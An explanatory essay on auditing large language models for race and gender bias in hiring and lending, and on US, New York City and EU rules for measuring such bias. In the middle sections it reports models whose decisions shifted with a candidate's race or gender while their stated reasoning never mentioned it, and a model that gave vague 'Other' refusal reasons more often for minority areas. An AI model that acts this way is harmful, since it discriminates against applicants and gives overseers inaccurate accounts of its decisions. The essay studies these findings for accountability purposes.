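Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so it is not a plausible explanation. Yet the model's answer was yes for about 92% of white names and 90% of Black names, an impact ratio of 0.98. An auditor who relied on the four-fifths rule would have passed a model whose answers demonstrably depended on names associated with race.

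The net gap can also hide how often a name matters. GPT-oss-120b had 1,382 mismatched pairs in favour of white names and 1,421 in favour of Black names, a gap of only 0.16 points. But it gave callbacks to only 13% of candidates, so in roughly six out of ten pairs where anyone got a callback, only one candidate did. The model may respond to names in ways that balance out, or its answers may vary for reasons unrelated to race. An auditor can check this by also swapping one white name for another and seeing whether the answers change as often.

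Real groups of applicants differ in more than their names, so a model that shows no gap between applications that differ only in name can still have a disparate impact. The employer can find that impact only by counting outcomes for each group.

### Why studies disagree about who benefits

Of the 13 newer models that Gao and colleagues tested for race, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on either race or gender. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias first overshot and then became more precise. This is plausible, but the evidence for a reversal depends on a single model from before 2024.

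Other experiments show the opposite pattern, sometimes for the same model. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini answered yes for women 1.9 percentage points more often than for men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked it and four other models to estimate salaries. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and had every model act as both an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

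Part of that gap came from adjectives such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. A further test used 300 résumés whose male and female versions differed only in name, title and pronouns. The male versions still got higher estimates from three of four models acting as the ordinary recruiter, but from only one of four acting as the senior expert. The salary and callback results are compatible, because a salary estimate may reflect a labour market in which men earn more, whereas a callback is a recommendation about what the employer should do. An employer that based its offers on the estimates would still pay women less.

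The contrast is sharper for Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest gap in favour of Black names in the hiring test. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested it and three other small models on 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had refused, all from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. The study compared the models' decisions on each application with their decisions on a copy relocated to a mostly white area of similar relative income in the same metropolitan region. The prompt stated the area's minority share but not the applicant's race. Llama-3.1-8B refused the original applications more often in every comparison, by 12.0 percentage points on average. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where it refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the relocated ones.

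This experiment tested lending, and the cue was a neighbourhood instead of a name. The prompts lacked credit scores, so the models may have relied on the neighbourhood more than they would with a full application. The researchers also used a prompt format on which the main models had not been tuned. The gap may be a different size in a real lender's system, but the experiment shows that a result for hiring can't replace a test of lending.

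The reasons for refusal varied too. Mistral-7B refused both versions at almost the same rate, but when it refused both, it gave the vague reason "Other" for 51.3% of applications from Hispanic areas in New York and for 7.7% of the relocated ones. An audit of approval rates alone would miss this difference, which matters because a refused applicant who gets "Other" doesn't know what to fix.

Some researchers state the applicant's group outright. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, had 18 models rate applicants for a loan, a job or a flat, and collected 17,280 ratings. On a 100-point scale, women scored 0.4 to 0.7 points more than men, and Black applicants scored 0.9 to 1.6 points more than white ones. The title is accurate but easy to overinterpret, because there is no sign of an extra penalty for the combination. In the loan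 test, Black women with degrees scored 2.94 points more than white men without them, while the separate effects of sex (0.53), race (0.94) and a degree (1.54) add up to 3.01. About half of the gap comes from education. There were exceptions, such as Claude Sonnet 5, which rated Black loan applicants lower than white ones.

### Realistic prompts bring out hidden gaps

Even for one model and one task, measured bias can depend on details of the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with simple hiring prompts that told the model not to discriminate. The gaps in interview rates by race and gender were close to zero, as earlier researchers had found. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture, and kept the warnings against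 bias. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11.

The pattern was hard to predict. When the prompt included a description of Meta, versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in their yes-or-no answers. The gaps vanished when the models explained their reasoning first, then returned when the prompt limited selection to the top 10% of candidates. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

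Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but none of its explanations mentioned either, so reading them didn't reveal the effect. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports a similar result for lending. Claude Sonnet 4 approved more loans for applicants from an ethnic minority, a difference of 0.06 in a test with 1,490 observations, but its reasoning rarely mentioned ethnicity.

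The prompts Karvonen and Marks used mostly lacked the detailed job descriptions a real employer would include. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found little or no average gap between groups when models had a clear description to match against. It also found exceptions. For example, the model Nemotron gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic male names and 85 with South Asian female names.

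### Prompt, training, internals or an outside rule?

The easiest way to enforce a requirement is to put an instruction in the prompt, which any deployer can do. In the mortgage experiment, Agarwal and colleagues compared several such instructions. The table gives the average gap in refusal rates between minority and white areas, in percentage points.

| Model | No instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
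|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

No instruction narrowed the gap in all three models. A general reminder to comply with fair-lending law raised Qwen's gap to 6.8 points and led it to give "Other" as a reason more often for minority areas. Leaving the minority share out of the prompt would have been simpler, though an address can reveal much the same information.

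Further training changes the model itself. Differences between generations of OpenAI's models suggest that training can shift a gap, but can also push it past zero. Training for a particular industry does not guarantee fairness. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B adapted for finance, had a smaller average gap, but it was still 8.8 points. A developer could add the difference between paired answers to the training objective, as a penalty or a limit, but would then have to check that the improvement held for new prompts.

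Karvonen and Marks instead edited the model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers that it computes for each word. They ran the model on texts that differed only in the person's race or gender and averaged the numbers for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction u that tracks the characteristic. While the model reads a résumé, the edit replaces each internal list v with

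v′ = v − (v · u − b) · u

where v · u measures how far v points in that direction and b is the midpoint between the groups. If one group averages 4 along u and the other averages 2, the edit sets every word to 3. The model can then no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart.

In four open models, this edit to the model's internals usually cut the gap to less than one point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college, which deleting names would not remove. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports that a related technique reduced discrimination in a lending simulation, and warns that prompts may mask bias without removing it. Most customers who rent a model cannot make such an edit because they lack access to its internals.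 Karvonen and Marks tested only two racial groups and two genders.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, argue that auditors should examine a model's internals even when its outputs look fair. In 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications, Gemma-3-12B showed no racial gap in approvals, although its internal representations of the two versions differed. Adding a multiple of the average difference at certain layers reversed nearly all decisions in one direction but few in the other. This is weak evidence of unfairness in normal use, because they added 5 to 40 times the average difference. Their retraining result is more worrying in practice, because adjusting fewer than 6,000 of the model's billions of parameters made it consistently biased. A customer who adapts a model should therefore repeat the fairness tests afterwards.

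The last option is to not use the language model to make the decision. An employer could use the model only to extract facts from a résumé, such as licences and years of experience, and then choose whom to interview using a separate formula with a fixed threshold. The employer can measure and constrain that formula like any other classifier. The extraction step still needs a paired test, because the model might extract more favourable facts from the same résumé under one name than another.

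An outside check can also look for individual decisions that a protected characteristic changed. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, scores each applicant twice, the second time with sex, race and similar features set to the values of the advantaged group. On census records, reviewing the 5% of decisions the method ranked highest found 55% of the people harmed. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio but did not bring it to legal parity, because the remaining features, such as education, also correlate with group membership. Barach did not test the method on a language model, where clues to group membership are scattered through free text and harder to change.

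### A requirement for one task

An employer can't specify fairness for everything a language model might do, but it can for one prompt and one decision. A requirement for résumé screening might read:

> Before launch, and after any change to the model or the prompt, the employer runs 5,000 paired applications for each type of job through the complete system, changing only names associated with race or sex. The gap in callback rates, including its margin of error, must be below two percentage points. The share of pairs that receive different decisions must not be significantly higher than when names change within a group. Every quarter, the employer also calculates the impact ratio for each job from its real applicants, and investigates any ratio below 0.8. The head of recruitment is responsible for these checks and suspends the system if it fails a paired test.

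The number of pairs depends on how often the answers differ. If d is the share of mismatched pairs and m is the desired margin of error, the employer needs about

n = 1.96² · d / m²

pairs when the gap is small. With 6% of pairs mismatched, as for GPT-3.5-turbo, a margin of one point takes about 2,300 pairs, and with 12% it takes about 4,600. Even a small employer can generate that many, whereas it might wait years for enough real applicants to measure an impact ratio precisely. It still needs the real applicants, because pymetrics' models showed adverse impact in some jobs even though the company had tested each model before release. Names also carry little information about disability or religion, so testing for those would need other changes to the résumé, such as a membership or an award.

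## What does the law require to be measured, and does it work?

Few laws call for a fairness requirement as specific as the one for résumé screening. Federal discrimination law in the United States makes some unjustified gaps between groups unlawful but does not require anyone to look for them. New York City requires employers to publish impact ratios but lets them keep using a tool whatever its ratios are. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data but does not specify a measure of it. New York City's law is the easiest of these to evaluate because it produces published results, and the evidence on it is discouraging.

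### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans workplace discrimination based on characteristics such as race, sex and religion. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court reviewed a North Carolina company's use of high-school diplomas and general ability tests to decide who could work outside its lowest-paid department. At the time, 34% of white men in the state and 12% of Black men had finished high school, a ratio of 0.35. Employees without diplomas who had been hired before the rule were doing those jobs well. The Court held that the Act bans practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", whatever the employer intended, unless they relate to the job.

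A 1989 decision made disparate impact cases much harder to win, and Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote the doctrine into Title VII. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, describes the three steps of such a case. An applicant who sues over a screening model must first show that it causes a significant statistical disparity. The employer can then defend the model by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative was available and the employer refused to adopt it.

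Normally the applicant must identify the particular practice that causes the gap. The 1991 Act makes an exception when the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, which may help people suing over a model that combines hundreds of features.

An employer cannot defend a biased early stage of selection by pointing to good final figures. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates passed a written promotion test at about 68% of the white rate, but the state then promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The Supreme Court still let those who had failed the test sue. Software that screens out applicants before a recruiter sees them plays a similar role to that test.

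The 1991 Act also limits how an employer can fix a gap. It forbids adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, based on race or sex. Separate thresholds for each group, which work well in fairness research, are therefore a poor option for an American employer.

These steps don't require an employer to compute selection rates, but they give it a reason to. An employer that has never compared its selection rates doesn't know whether it could lose at the first step, and it will struggle at the second if it has never checked whether its model predicts job performance. The 1978 hiring guidelines made such checks routine by asking employers to keep records by race and sex.

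### Federal agencies stop enforcing it

President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 told federal agencies to make disparate impact a low priority. In September 2025 the EEOC ordered its staff to close all disparate-impact investigations, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. One of these investigations concerned Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver who said the company's quotas left no time for toilet breaks and that this harmed women more than men. Cross sued the EEOC, but a judge dismissed the case because Cross had no standing to challenge the agency's priorities, and suggested suing Amazon directly.

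The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) went further on June 9, 2026, when it called the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets and applies them. In its view, the doctrine should reach only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Religion Clause (2026) quotes the three conditions the office would impose. Courts would presume that a selection procedure is job-related unless it is irrational or arbitrary. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice itself, rather than outside factors, caused the gap. They would also need evidence of an alternative that is "equally effective" for the employer. Under that last condition, a company would not have to give up any performance for a smaller gap.

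The EEOC has not finished rescinding its own guidelines. Ogletree, a law firm, reports that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. In July, the EEOC (2026) also proposed to end the EEO-1 report, in which larger employers count their staff by race, sex and type of job.

Other agencies have moved in the same direction. The Transportation Department rescinded its disparate-impact regulation in June (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department rescinded its own in July (ABC News, *Education department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact discrimination cases in August (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has rolled back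 its fair-lending rules and faces a second lawsuit over that decision (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general responded with *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, which states that neither the President nor a federal agency can rewrite a law that Congress passed. Their position is strong for employment, because the three steps are in the statute and applicants can sue without the EEOC. Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* also says that the federal actions are not binding, but predicts that they will affect private employers.

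The reply is weaker for programmes that receive federal money, such as hospitals and schools. Their disparate-impact rules come from agency regulations under Title VI, a different part of the Civil Rights Act, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue to enforce those regulations. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) examines the health department's decision to drop its disparate-impact regulations. Title VI now offers much less protection to a patient harmed by something like the care-management algorithm, which nobody designed to disadvantage Black people.

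### The case for and against the doctrine

The main objection is that the doctrine pushes employers towards the racial decision-making that the law forbids. Knappenberger quotes the Office of Legal Counsel as calling the EEOC's approach a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate". The standard example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was racial discrimination, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case.

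pymetrics is an example of this pressure at work. It refused to release any model with an impact ratio below 0.8 on its test group, without first asking whether the gap was justified. A company that treats the impact ratio as the whole legal test, when it is only the first step, is doing roughly what the critics fear, though the law lets it defend a gap that serves a genuine need.

Defenders reply that the doctrine removes barriers that serve no purpose, such as Duke Power's diploma rule. The attorneys general add that it can expose well-disguised intentional discrimination. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former leaders of the federal agencies argue that the Supreme Court has enforced the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact side by side for years. They criticise the Justice Department for relying on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci*.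 The department can also cite a newer precedent, *Louisiana v. Callais*, which Mondaq describes as requiring a strong inference of intentional discrimination in voting-rights cases. It is unclear whether the Court would extend that reasoning to employment.

A test of likely intent would miss most of the problem in machine learning, because a model can learn a proxy for race from its training data without anyone wanting it to or knowing that it has. Under the Justice Department's reading, a vendor could also defend almost any feature with some plausible connection to work. The objection about racial pressure deserves a better answer than that reading, which is to take the second step seriously and ask employers for evidence that their models predict performance.

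### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on hiring software shows how hard it is to reach the stage of measuring bias. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and got none of them. Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools disadvantage applicants who are Black, over 40 or disabled. Workday was not the employer, so the claim is that it acted as the employers' agent. The court let the case go ahead in July 2024, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). The EEOC supported Mobley at that stage, citing guidance that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

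In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. The standard at this stage is lenient because the court examines the evidence more closely later (DWT, 2025). More than 15,000 people have joined.

The plaintiffs then sought Workday's bias tests and its customers' applicant data. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep the tests secret because its lawyers had selected the data for them and their purpose was legal advice. Workday's public fact sheet mentions its bias testing, but the judge held that this did not waive the privilege. The judge also declined to make Workday hand over the applicant data, since Workday has no legal right to demand it from its customers. Maatman and colleagues note that some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The plaintiffs did win access to Workday's EEO-1 documents, the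 type of report that the EEOC now proposes to abolish.

The ruling on privilege gives a cautious company less reason to avoid testing for bias if the results can stay with its lawyers. But the company can then advertise that it tests while nobody outside can see what it found.

Workday has since lost an attempt to remove claims under California law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In July, the same source reports, the judge refused to let it appeal early on whether applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse a wider class action over race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that there is no evidence that its tools ever scored the overwhelming majority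 of the 15,000. It adds that applicants report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not record it. These are one side's arguments, and the hearing is on March 9, 2027. If Workday wins, the 15,000 would have to sue individually. More than three years after the case began, the court has made no finding on whether the tools select older or Black applicants less often.

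### What New York City makes employers publish

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job in the city unless an independent auditor has checked the tool within the past year. The city's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023), sets out what the auditor must calculate.

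If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If the tool only scores people, the auditor calculates each group's "scoring rate", the share of the group that scores above the sample median. The auditor then uses these rates to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

The employer must post a summary on its website. The summary must include the number of applicants, the rate and the ratio for every category, along with the source of the data, the number of people whose category is unknown, and the dates of the audit and the tool's first use. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool on them.

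The law sets no minimum ratio. The guidance states that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and change nothing, though it might then face a claim under another law.

The scoring rate is a weak measure because few employers interview half their applicants, and a gap that is small at the median can be much larger among the top scorers.

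Employers also have a lot of freedom over which data an audit uses. An audit can pool results from many employers, even for dissimilar jobs, as long as the employer relying on it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. This is how pymetrics' published audit could look good even though many individual positions showed adverse impact. If there are too few real applicants, the auditor can use invented or specially collected "test data", for which the city sets no standard. Auditors can leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. They are not allowed to estimate race from names and addresses, so anyone who declines to state their race ends up in the unknown category.

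### What 116 audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no public list, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching company websites. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one.

Three-quarters of the reports used data from real applicants, 16% used test data, and the researchers couldn't tell which kind the rest used. One audit based on test data had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another had exactly equal selection rates for every group. Neither audit measures how its tool affects real people. When audits used real applicants' data, readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit. Several companies appeared to have posted results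 from the same analysis.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with an earlier finding, cited by Gerchick and colleagues, that 96% of published ratios were above 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit reports 15 ratios and each has an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance that at least one does is 46%. Some low ratios will come from small groups and mean little. None of the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from a comparison by sex alone.

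The calculations were also unreliable. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, but 54% of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had left some groups out when choosing the comparison group.

Missing data matter more. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several these people far outnumbered those who had. To find out what the gaps could hide, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest possible selection rate for each group:

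selected / (applied + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

Here "selected" and "applied" count the group's known members, and x is the number of people whose group is unknown. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 Black applicants and half of the white applicants, the group with the highest selection rate. The published ratio is 0.90. If another 50 people did not state their race, the rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 45/150 to 95/150, and the ratio from 0.60 to 1.27.

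By this method, the true value of 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. This is an upper limit because it assumes that every applicant whose group is unknown belongs to the group in question and that the tool rejected all of them. Gerchick and colleagues say the first assumption is unlikely. When they instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as applicants whose group is known, 28% of the ratios could be below 0.8.

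The range would be narrower if the employer published how many of the unknown applicants its tool selected. It has this figure, but the law does not require the employer to publish it. If the tool selected 25 of the 50 in the example, at most 25 can be rejected Black applicants. The lowest possible selection rate for Black applicants is then 45/125, and the lowest ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.72, with the white rate still held at 50%.

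Companies rarely mention these limits. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### Employers that publish nothing

Most employers have no audit on their website. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers a few months after enforcement began. They found 18 audits and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool.

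The study explains why nobody can know how many of the 95% of employers without an audit were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software, and only the one that gives the score the most weight would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. The study calls the result "null compliance", because the absence of an audit might mean that the employer has no such tool, thinks its tool is exempt, has never heard of the law, or is ignoring it.

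An employer also has a financial reason to withhold a bad result. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but a published ratio of 0.6 could attract a discrimination suit that costs far more. If employers with bad results are more likely to withhold them, the published audits will look better than the tools in general. The study suggests that employers' discretion may help explain why nearly all the ratios it found were above 0.8.

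### The Comptroller's audit of the enforcers

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department's first two years of enforcing the law and judged enforcement "ineffective". The department mostly waits for complaints and receives hardly any. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

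The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. These were unconfirmed, but the gap is too large to attribute to differences in judgment. All 32 companies had published something, so even the Comptroller's count excludes companies that published nothing.

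The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm is paid to carry out these audits, it declined to investigate why complaints are so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to pursue all the potential violations that the Comptroller had found. Its statement about non-compliance is therefore hard to credit, because a department that relies on rare complaints would see few violations even if there were many.

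This may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a bigger budget, more staff and a new data-analysis division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. The alert covers the department's work in general, and the department's early priorities have included pricing and subscriptions as well as algorithms.

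### Other states

No other state has copied New York City's table of ratios. Most have extended their existing discrimination law to cover software. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even unintentionally. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems and require employers to keep related records for four years. They also make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence when an applicant sues. New Jersey's civil-rights agency confirmed in January 2025 guidance that the state's discrimination law covers disparate impact from algorithms.

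Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since October 1, 2026, an employer in Connecticut cannot defend itself by arguing that an automated tool made the decision. The state's human-rights commission may consider anti-bias testing but does not have to.

The more ambitious laws are unstable. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, for example, would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed the Act and then, before it took effect, replaced it with SB 26-189, signed on May 14, 2026.

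California and Connecticut reward employers for testing for bias but don't require it, which is a sensible way to use the incentive in disparate-impact law. An employer that is sued can use careful testing as evidence, and will have to explain itself if it didn't test carefully. But applicants don't see the test results unless somebody sues.

### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, systems that select job applicants, score people's credit or decide on public benefits are high-risk. Article 10 requires their developers to examine the training and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. Where appropriate, the instructions for users must describe how well the system performs for particular groups.

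The Act addresses the conflict with privacy law that has made European bias audits awkward. Data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation are "special categories", which organisations may normally process only on narrow grounds. Article 10(5) lets a developer of a high-risk system use them where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The developer must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other organisations, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. Sex and age are not special categories, so a developer can compare those groups under the ordinary privacy rules.

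Even with this permission to use the data, a lender that has never recorded its customers' ethnicity has to persuade them to state it, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse. The duty to delete the data afterwards also makes it harder for an outsider to repeat the analysis.

Article 10 specifies no metric or limit. Much of the detail is supposed to come from technical standards, including prEN 18283, a standard on managing bias that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting. Once the Commission formally accepts a standard, a developer that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. A committee of technical experts will therefore have a large say in what counts as adequate testing, even though part of that choice is moral, as the conflict between metrics shows.

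For hiring, credit and benefits, the developer certifies that its own system complies. National authorities can inspect the system later and impose fines. These duties were originally due to apply on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the standards were not ready. For uses such as hiring and credit, the new date would be December 2, 2027 at the latest.

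### The regimes compared

| Regime | Metric named | Threshold | Timing | Publication | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII (US) | None in the statute; courts look at disparities and significance tests | None fixed | After someone complains or sues | None | Courts; the EEOC has stopped investigating disparate impact |
| Local Law 144 (New York City) | Impact ratio, from selection or scoring rates | None | Before use, then every year | Summary on the employer's website | An auditor the employer hires; the city, mostly after complaints |
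| California and Illinois | None | None | After someone complains or sues | No group results | State agencies and courts |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | None; standards in preparation | None | Before sale, with monitoring afterwards | No group results for the public | The developer, then national authorities |

None of these laws sets a maximum gap, and for good reason. A fixed limit encourages developers to aim for the number, and a gap that is justified in one job may be indefensible in another. But a law without a limit needs someone who can demand an explanation for a ratio of 0.7. Nobody has that role under New York's Local Law 144, and the federal agency that used to do this has withdrawn.

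Some fixes would be easy. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place, in a standard machine-readable format, and keep the old ones available. The ratios would be much more informative if audits gave separate results for each job and reported how many applicants with unknown demographics the tool selected. Adding a threshold would be riskier while employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, because a company that expected to fall short, say with a ratio of 0.75, would have one more reason to conclude that its software does not "substantially assist" hiring decisions.
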